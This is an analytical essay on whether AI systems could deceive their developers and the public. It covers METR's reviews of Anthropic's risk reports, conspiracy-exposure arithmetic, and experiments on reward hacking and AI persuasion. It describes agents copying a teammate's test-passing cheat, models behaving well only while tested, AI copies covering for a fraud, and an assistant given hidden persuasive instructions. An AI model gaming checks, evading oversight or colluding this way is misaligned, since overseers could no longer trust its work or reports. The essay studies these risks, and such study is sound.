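An AI developer has to decide whether its models are deceiving it, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe the developer. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Part of the argument is that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The rest relies on its assessments of how the models behave and on safeguards like those of any large company. Anthropic monitors what the models do in internal use, restricts what they can access and reviews their changes to its code. If those safeguards work, a model trying to cause harm would face separated duties and records that it couldn't easily edit.

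A developer can also run the same model thousands of times and compare the results, which the SEC could not do with Madoff. But models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found weaknesses in several of the supporting arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited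 capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its assessment methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

That is a much weaker assurance than "low risk" suggests. A bank may never have been robbed because its locks are good or because the burglars who tried were incompetent, and only good locks will protect it from better burglars. If METR is right, Anthropic was in something like the second position in the summer of 2026, so the assurance would lose value as its models improved unless its safeguards improved too.

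The October review was also less independent than an auditor would wish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. But as with the SEC in 1992, the documents came from the organisation under review. There is no sign that Anthropic misled its reviewers, but a review of this kind would not necessarily find out if a developer did.

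METR had much more access for two reviews that it published on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had less reason to suspect this. A check by outsiders with private data changed the answer, much as the colleges' measurements did in Gujarat.

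However, the public could not see most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, which makes it harder for a company to withhold evidence without the public knowing. Outsiders still have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed.

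These arrangements include at most a partial version of one of the Gujarat reforms. METR's staff examine the developer's evidence themselves, as the colleges measured the factories' pollution, but they need the developer's permission. No regulator assigned METR to Anthropic, and no second evaluator repeats a random share of its work without warning. The Gujarat experiment can't show what those reforms would achieve at an AI company, where a checker needs months to understand the systems and a leak could help competitors. But in Gujarat, auditors who had seemed hopelessly compromised became fairly accurate within two years, and most of them were working for the same firms as before.

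## Who must be fooled, with how many accomplices and for how long

Even when an AI developer is subject to good outside checks, very few people may decide whether to release a model. If a company with 3,000 staff leaves the decision to a committee of five of them, misleading those five is enough. The size of an institution or a public therefore matters less than how many people's beliefs settle the outcome, how many accomplices the liar needs, and how long the lie has to last.

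### The people who decide

Suppose an unsafe model has a 60% chance of convincing any one member of the committee that it is safe, and the members judge independently. If all five must approve, the model is approved 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. If any three are enough, it is approved 68% of the time. The size of the 3,000-person staff doesn't affect either probability.

The members may err together, though, like the boiler company's nine directors, because they probably read the same test results. Suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of passing the company's tests. If it passes, each member has a 90% chance of believing it is safe, and if it fails, a 30% chance. Each member still has a 60% chance of being wrong overall, but their errors are no longer independent, which changes the committee's chance of being wrong.

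| Votes needed for release | Members judge independently | Members share one set of tests |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 8% | 30% |
| Any three | 68% | 58% |
| Any one | 99% | 92% |

If every member must approve a release, sharing the tests nearly quadruples the chance of a mistake, to 30%. Adding five members who read the same results would lower it to 17%. Suppose the company instead kept the original five and added a second test, which an unsafe model also passes half the time, independently of the first. The chance would then fall to 15%, if the members were as doubtful after one failure as after two.

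An AI model also only has to behave well while the testers are watching, not argue its case before a committee, so the most important person to deceive may be the one who designs the tests or summarises the results. Madoff similarly had to satisfy only the few examiners the SEC sent.

After a refusal, the company may be able to adjust the model and resubmit it until the committee agrees. If the chance of approval is about 8% at each attempt, it rises to about 55% over ten independent attempts. It would be lower if the committee remembered why it refused the first time.

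The decisive people in a public are harder to identify, but they may be a small fraction of it. In an election with ten million votes and a gap of one percentage point, a lie changes the winner if it makes slightly more than 50,000 people switch sides, even if the other 99.5% of voters ignore it. Hagen (2022) adds in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that a cover-up can work even when some outsiders know the truth. It may be enough that most of the people who matter don't believe those outsiders, or feel powerless to act.

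### The people who must keep quiet

A lie that needs accomplices can also fail because one of them exposes it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a simple model in which everyone who shares a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and one leak is enough. If N people share the secret, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is the one-detector formula applied to accomplices instead of outside observers. Grimes uses this figure as a constant yearly rate, so the chance that the secret has come out after t years is 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)).

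Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that employees or contractors had exposed. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data on an enormous scale under a programme called PRISM; government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to study the disease; and the FBI did unsound forensic work. He assumed that by the time each scandal broke, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%.

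| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate to favour the conspirators. His best-known example is the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. NASA's workforce peaked at 411,000 in 1965, and if all those people had known, the chance of exposure would have reached 95% in 3.7 years. If the chance of exposure must stay below 5%, about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years, but only 125 can keep one for a century.

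The formula's yearly rate can never exceed one, so adding people to an already large conspiracy barely shortens the time to exposure. Grimes estimates that 714,000 drug company employees could hide a cure for cancer for 3.2 years before the chance of exposure reached 95%, hardly less time than NASA's smaller workforce could hide a faked moon landing. If the individual risks simply added up, the moon hoax would reach 95% in 1.8 years. This cap makes large conspiracies look slightly safer than they should, so it doesn't weaken his case against them.

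The original paper also made a mathematical error in its treatment of groups that shrink as their members die. It multiplied the total time elapsed by the current rate of leaks, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out rose for some years and then fell, which is impossible. Within days, commenters in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the equations flawed and the inputs unsupportable. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, traces the problem to a basic calculus mistake. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the risk as the group shrinks. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

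The value of p is a more serious problem. A thousand people have a 4% chance of exposing a secret within ten years at Grimes's lowest rate, and an 89% chance at the rate from the FBI case. Three cases are too few to show which rate is closer to normal, but Grimes kept the lowest one when he applied the corrected formula to the pandemic in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

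Hagen objects that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out. If many others never come out, the true rate of exposure is lower than his estimate, and nobody can count the secrets that are still being kept. Grimes accepts that this may bias his estimate, but thinks his other assumptions more than offset the bias.

Hagen also objects that Grimes counted everyone on the payroll instead of the people who knew. Perhaps only a few hundred people could have exposed a faked moon landing. With 300 people and Grimes's rate, the chance of exposure would take about 2,400 years to reach 95%. However, Grimes overcounted in the same way when he estimated the rate. If only 1% of NSA staff knew about PRISM, the rate was about a hundred times higher than he thought, and if 1% of NASA's workforce knew about the hoax, the chance of exposure would again reach 95% in 3.7 years. The overcounting matters when one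 organisation shares its secrets with a much larger fraction of its staff than the other does.

The model's weakest assumption seems to be that one leak is enough to expose a secret. As Hagen points out, an AT&T technician said in 2006 that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees also raised the alarm, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. In the Tuskegee case, the doctors published their findings in medical journals throughout the study. A group that included health service employees wrote to two national newspapers about it and got no response. Grimes's p is therefore closer to the chance that someone leaks a secret, has proof and finds an audience willing to act.

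### Thirty years of silence about Bletchley Park

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, read German messages encrypted with Enigma machines. The intelligence they produced was called Ultra. According to the museum at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking organisation employed nearly 9,000 people by 1945. The public learned almost nothing about their work until 1974, when a former air force officer, Frederick Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*.

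At Grimes's lowest rate, a constant group of 9,000 has a 35% chance of keeping a secret for the 29 years from 1945 to 1974, so their success is not very surprising and doesn't refute the idea that large groups can't keep secrets. If 30,000 people had known, the chance would be about 3.5%. At the FBI rate, even the 9,000 would have less than one chance in a billion, so the case is evidence against that rate, at least for secrets of this kind.

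Also, far fewer people knew enough to reveal the whole secret than worked at Bletchley Park. The Register's *Bletchley Park remembers 'forgotten genius' Gordon Welchman* (2015) notes that most staff did not know what their colleagues in other huts were doing. The Official Secrets Act barred even couples who had met at Bletchley from discussing their work. Most staff presumably also thought the secret was worth keeping, unlike the FBI's whistleblower.

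*Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) describes how British intelligence officials tried to keep Ultra secret after the war. They planned to tell official historians about it and then order them to leave it out of their books. Officials also screened the memoirs of generals and ministers. In 1948 the head of the Secret Intelligence Service persuaded Churchill to paraphrase the wartime telegrams in his history of the war, because the exact texts might have helped the Russians to break British codes. Aldrich calls the programme of official history "the last deception operation of the Second World War". Readers got a largely accurate account of the fighting that left out one of the main reasons for Allied success.

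British officials expected the secrecy around Ultra to fail. German records were already open, and anyone who compared them with British ones might notice how quickly Allied commanders had reacted to German moves. But for almost thirty years no historian published the conclusion that Britain had been reading German ciphers. The Soviet government knew about Ultra from John Cairncross, its agent at Bletchley, but had no wish to publish what he passed on. After a former minister, Duff Cooper, described one wartime deception in a thinly disguised novel in 1950, the British government eventually let the officer who had run the operation publish his own account. He presented it as an isolated stunt and didn't mention Ultra, so his account became part of the cover story.

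Insiders revealed the secret. Masterman published his account of the double agents in 1972, after the foreign secretary, a former student at his Oxford college, refused to have him prosecuted. Winterbotham's book followed two years later. By then the government had less reason to resist. A British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union had embarrassed the secret services with his memoirs, and some officials wanted the public to hear about a success. Britain and the United States had also been reading the messages of poorer countries that kept using Enigma machines after the war, but those machines were wearing out. The journalist Anthony Cave Brown had probably discovered Ultra already and was writing a book about it.

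Secrecy was easier to keep at Bletchley than in most cases because the accomplices believed in the cause and could be prosecuted for talking, and the state could influence what historians wrote. A company that sells leaking valves has few of these advantages. But Bletchley does show that a public of millions, including professional historians with access to relevant records, can miss something important for decades.

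### Copies as accomplices

An AI system might need fewer human accomplices to carry out a deception. Suppose a fraud needs fifty people for ten years to forge records, answer auditors and run false companies, and each person has a 1% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If copies of one AI system take over 47 of the roles and never reveal anything, the chance that the remaining three people all stay silent is 74%. The copies could also fill posts that a company had separated to prevent fraud, which would allow the kind of collusion that makes fraud by several employees so costly.

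This depends on the copies staying silent, which they might not do. Copies of one model have much the same dispositions, unlike fifty people with different consciences and grievances, so if one copy would admit the fraud when an auditor asked a certain question, the others probably would too. An investigator can also question a copy thousands of times without its remembering earlier attempts. If it reveals the truth in one conversation out of a thousand on average, there is a 95% chance that it will do so at least once in 3,000 conversations. However, the investigator needs a copy that has the relevant records or memories. A fresh copy wouldn't know about the fraud, and could reveal only whether the model is the kind that would take part.

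A company could instead use different AI systems and hope that they would report one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how agents respond to a cheating teammate. The study consisted of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

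Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of one another's code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also depended on the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team members cheated.

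Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat had official approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when the cheat was labeled as accepted. If an institution relied on AI agents to check one another and approved the first piece of bad work, many of its checkers would therefore start cheating too.

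Models differed greatly, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. Even if a model usually joins in cheating, a few agents running it may stay honest. If each of twenty agents independently has a 94% chance of joining in, there is a 71% chance that at least one does not.

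But an agent that refuses to cheat may still not expose anyone who does. Claude reported a fault in the test, not a teammate. The warnings came from agents that Vaid had set up to give them, so they show what a warning can achieve but not how often agents would volunteer one. Vaid mentions another study in which agents did report a cheat to their group but had no way to stop it.

The study is also weak evidence about deceiving people. It had no human participants, and no agent had to hide anything, because the cheats were in plain view in the shared record. Many agents said they copied a cheat because an earlier one had been accepted, so they may have concluded that the rule no longer applied. Accomplices in a fraud have to know what the victim would object to and conceal it, perhaps under questioning. An agent that openly copies a teammate's shortcut might or might not do that.

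### How long the lie has to last

In Grimes's model, a small group's risk of exposure depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. A hundred people who keep a secret for ten years run about the same risk as a thousand who keep it for one. Halving the time a lie must last therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the number of accomplices.

Suppose a lie has a 5% chance of being discovered each month. It then has a 96% chance of lasting three weeks, a 54% chance of lasting a year and a 0.2% chance of lasting ten years. Three weeks may be all the engineer needs, whereas a tobacco company that wants to keep selling cigarettes has to sustain doubt for decades. Hagen likewise argues that many conspiracies succeed if they stay secret until they have achieved their purpose, even if everyone learns about them afterwards.

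A deceiver can stop lying once the lie has led to an act that no one can reverse. If a developer runs an unsafe model only on its own computers, it can switch the model off when it discovers the deception. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. The same committee might make both decisions on the same evidence, but a model that deceived it would have to keep up the deception much longer if the weights stayed private. Someone who wants to deceive voters likewise has to keep up the lie only until a fixed date, because a correction after the election rarely changes the result.

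Institutions can respond by delaying the irreversible step, but a delay achieves little unless someone uses the time to check for deception. If the chance of discovering the lie is 5% per month, waiting six months before publishing the weights gives a 26% chance of discovering it first. If active testing raises the monthly chance to 30%, the same delay gives an 88% chance.

A patient liar can also spend years preparing without telling a lie that anyone could easily discover. For years, one volunteer did most of the maintenance on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that many Linux computers use. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful code. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, pressed the volunteer to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to release new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor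 that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands remotely on affected computers.

About five weeks later, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, found the backdoor and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test editions of Linux, and most of the world's servers could not yet install it.

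Millions of people depended on the program, but the volunteer's trust was enough to get the backdoor into it. The operation may have needed no outside accomplices, because the people applying the pressure were invented. Most of Jia Tan's work before 2024 was real, so there was little to discover while the volunteer's trust was growing. If, to use invented figures, the chance of discovery was 1% a month for thirty months and 50% a month once the backdoor was in place, the long preparation was much less risky than the last few weeks. Years of good behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of good intentions.

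The discovery depended on luck as well as on the number of people using the test editions. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and if he had ignored the slow logins, another user might have investigated them. But all the users depended on the same half-second delay, and if the backdoor had run faster, they might all have missed it. Like Grimes's three scandals, the case is known only because it was exposed.

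AI could make this kind of patience easier. A person has to spend years on each false identity, whereas one AI system might run many at once. But developers often replace their models within months, so a model with a plan that takes years would have to keep running or pass the plan to a successor. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. Fresh agents that inherited only their notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. This suggests that a habit doesn't easily pass to a successor by accident, though a model that meant to instruct its successor might write better notes.

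An attacker who ran many campaigns at once would have better odds, just as the valve maker did by approaching ten companies, but only if discovering one campaign didn't lead people to the others. A single system would probably write similar code and build trust in similar ways in each campaign, so an engineer who found one backdoor would have some idea where to look for the rest.

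## How far AI-written messages move a whole public

Jia Tan needed the trust of one volunteer, but someone who wants to change the result of an election has to influence tens of thousands of voters, most of whom will never see any particular message. A message's average effect on the public is its average effect on the people who receive it, multiplied by the share of the public who receive it. If a conversation with a chatbot moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 2% of voters have that conversation, average opinion moves by 0.2 points.

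More persuasive messages can't easily make up for poor reach. If the chatbot became 50% more persuasive, average opinion would move by 0.3 points, but if it instead reached 4% of voters, average opinion would move by 0.4. The effect also fades. If 40% of it remains after a month, the original 0.2-point shift shrinks to 0.08.

In most experiments, researchers pay people to read the message, so they measure only its effect on those who receive it. They also mostly measure persuasion, not deception.

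### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

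Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and telling them to argue with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive. Giving them personal data about the participant added less than half a point. In one form of training, a second model picked the reply most likely to persuade from at least a dozen candidates. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need the cooperation of a large AI company.

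The models that persuaded best made the most factual claims, and a larger share of their claims were wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would move people by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

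False claims don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A propagandist who only wants voters to oppose a tax might do as well with true claims, chosen the way the tobacco companies chose their studies. But someone who needs voters to believe a particular falsehood doesn't have that option, and the experiment didn't test whether participants believed the individual claims.

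Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. On average, they moved 2 to 3 points towards its candidate. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. Americans had probably formed firmer opinions of their candidates, which made those opinions harder for a chatbot to change.

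Few of these shifts changed how people intended to vote. David Rand, a senior author, put the share who reported such a change at about one in 25 participants in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland. In the earlier example of an election with ten million votes and a one-percentage-point gap, slightly more than 50,000 people had to switch sides. At the American rate, the chatbot would have to talk to about 1.25 million voters, even if every change went its way. If only a third of the changes lasted until polling day, it would have to talk to 3.75 million. A rival campaign's chatbot would also undo some of the changes.

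AI systems can now persuade better than skilled people in written conversation, as Clark reported. This finding comes from experiments in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more.

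The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore depends on people reading several long replies. These participants had agreed to a paid conversation, whereas a voter who sees a political post on her phone may look at it for only two seconds.

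### Getting people to act

A change of opinion matters to a campaign only if it affects what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

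The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, the two effects showed no significant correlation, though with so few versions the researchers could have missed a moderate one. But the instruction to argue with information, which was among the best at changing opinions, was the worst of the eight at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

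A deceiver may therefore be able to affect an election without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. A false rumour that one party plans to cut pensions could prompt people who already disliked the party to vote, and an experiment that measured only their opinion of it might show no effect. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers caution that the effect may be smaller for actions that require more effort.

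### What it costs to be heard

Political campaigns have to pay for attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both reaching and persuading voters. In their experiments, chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive, and each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points about a month later. They then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, through advertisements on Meta's platforms and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

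| Method | Cost of each conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Votes gained at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 if half of American adults saw the advertisement |
| Chatbot, paid users from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 from a month-long campaign |

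The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its effect in real life, while the video would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. The 12 experts they asked about the video gave answers ranging from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. At the median, the YouTube advertisement would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta were less engaged than those in the experiments.

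Newer models should be somewhat more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that 2025 models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the longer-term effect grew in the same proportion, the chatbot's cost per voter would fall by about a third. But people would still have to be willing to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

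People also say they dislike this kind of campaigning. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Both groups found AI contact less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. However, the study did not find a consistent drop in willingness to take part. Disclosing that a message is AI-written may not protect those who do take part, since Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that readers were just as easily persuaded when they knew an AI had written the message.

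Given such limits, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026) that most people will go on following little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve on a large scale. They think AI will make the most difference by helping groups with few resources produce propaganda, and by letting governments build their preferred version of events into the models. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, describes what is already an example of the first, a Russian-backed website that used AI to publish far more articles. Readers found the articles as credible as before, but publishing more of them doesn't guarantee more readers.

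Russia's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election had trouble reaching the people it needed. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, compared Americans' survey answers with the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the campaign's posts. If 1,000 users saw 100,000 of these posts in total, ten of them would have seen an average of 7,000 each, and the other 990 about 30 each.

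Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Trump, were the most heavily exposed to the fake accounts. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions or voting. They could have missed a small effect, and they didn't study other platforms or the news stories that quoted the accounts. Making messages easier to write would not alone have improved this campaign's reach, although an AI swarm that joined many different communities might reach a wider range of people.

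### Assistants that people already use

A company that runs a popular AI assistant already has an audience. More than a billion people use AI, and many consult it about work, money and health. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Users noticed at once, but a company could give its assistant a subtler instruction.

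Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of such an instruction in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

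Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the quiet argument would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points.

Many participants never received the message. After five weeks, only a third of those with the modified assistant had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but by the end 40% still hadn't encountered it. The message shifted the views of those who did receive it by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The sentences about basic income usually came to about 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants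 whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no further.

Timing explains part of the tenfold difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If 40% of it remained after a month, as in the British experiment with GPT-4o, it would be about four times as large as the quiet effect. Participants who happened to have a suitable conversation the day before the final survey shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, about three times the average. The researchers warn against concluding that the timing caused the larger shift, since these people differed from the others in what they talked about. But if the effect of brief mentions fades within days, a company might do better to concentrate its effort just before an election.

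On average, users rated the modified assistant about an eighth of a point more biased than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it and used it just as much. One user's faint impression could not have proved anything, but the difference showed in the average of a thousand users' ratings. Outsiders could find stronger evidence by regularly asking an assistant the same questions and watching for changes in its answers, as Velez and colleagues suggest. Many people can record a covert campaign because it has to appear in what the assistant tells them.

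Even a small effect could matter if one assistant had enough users. If half of the ten million voters in the close election used it and 1% of them switched sides, 50,000 votes would move, almost exactly enough to close the gap. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect in a real election, though, because they chose basic income as a subject on which opinions should be easy to change.

Users sometimes bring up elections themselves, so an assistant doesn't have to. Conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. Even at these rates, a hundred users who each had ten conversations a week for ten weeks would together have about fifty conversations on the subject and make about one request for a recommendation. Most of these conversations would probably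 be with people who follow politics closely, who are the hardest to persuade.

The experiment is good evidence that a hidden instruction would do little to change political opinions. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the assistant argued for a position and did not try to plant a particular falsehood. A voter who asks whether a candidate has a criminal record may have no existing belief that a false answer would contradict, and then the resistance that Mercier describes would not protect her. Someone would have to measure how often people ask such questions, how often they believe the answers and how often they check them.

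### When a misled public gets another source

A voter can correct a false answer only if she can find a true one elsewhere. In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared places with and without the signal in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011). After they accounted for other differences between these places, access to the signal depended largely on chance.

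They estimate that NTV reduced the government party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3. That is a very large effect for a party that won only about 23% nationally. Viewers had watched the channel for weeks, and many people probably had no settled opinion of the party because it was only a few months old. NTV also already had an audience, unlike a chatbot that advertises for conversations.

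NTV was independent of the government but not impartial. Its owner supported a rival party, so the study shows the effect a competing account can have, whether or not it is more accurate. It also shows why a government might want to control such a channel. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, and the public lost its only national alternative.

Giving people access to another source may not help, because they may not use it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to software that bypasses China's internet censorship. Nearly half never activated it, and almost none of the rest used it to read blocked foreign news.

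Chen and Yang then encouraged some students to read the news by paying them for correct answers to quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the quizzes stopped. They learned about events that censors had hidden, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. The students therefore seem to have lacked interest at first partly because they didn't know what they were missing. Only a little of what they learned reached their roommates.

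Corrections, like propaganda, affect only the people who see them. If uncensored news would correct a false belief in 80% of its readers, but only 3% of the public read it, it would correct the belief in 2.4% of the public. A government can therefore maintain a false belief despite a few gaps in its censorship, as long as most people have no reason to look for them. An AI assistant that used uncensored sources might reach many more people, because they would consult it for other reasons. An assistant that repeated the government's version, as Nyhan and colleagues fear, would have the same reach.

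### AI accounts that posed as people

Over about four months between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were AI-generated. Some comments included an invented personal history relevant to the discussion, such as that of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

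Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. For some of the AI comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, but this helped very little. People on this forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, and many human comments there are short and careless, so the comparison probably exaggerates the AI's advantage over a serious human opponent.

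The experiment deceived people about who was talking to them, and according to the draft, no user ever raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. Reddit's automatic filters blocked some of the accounts, but the others kept posting. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the members in April. Many members were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

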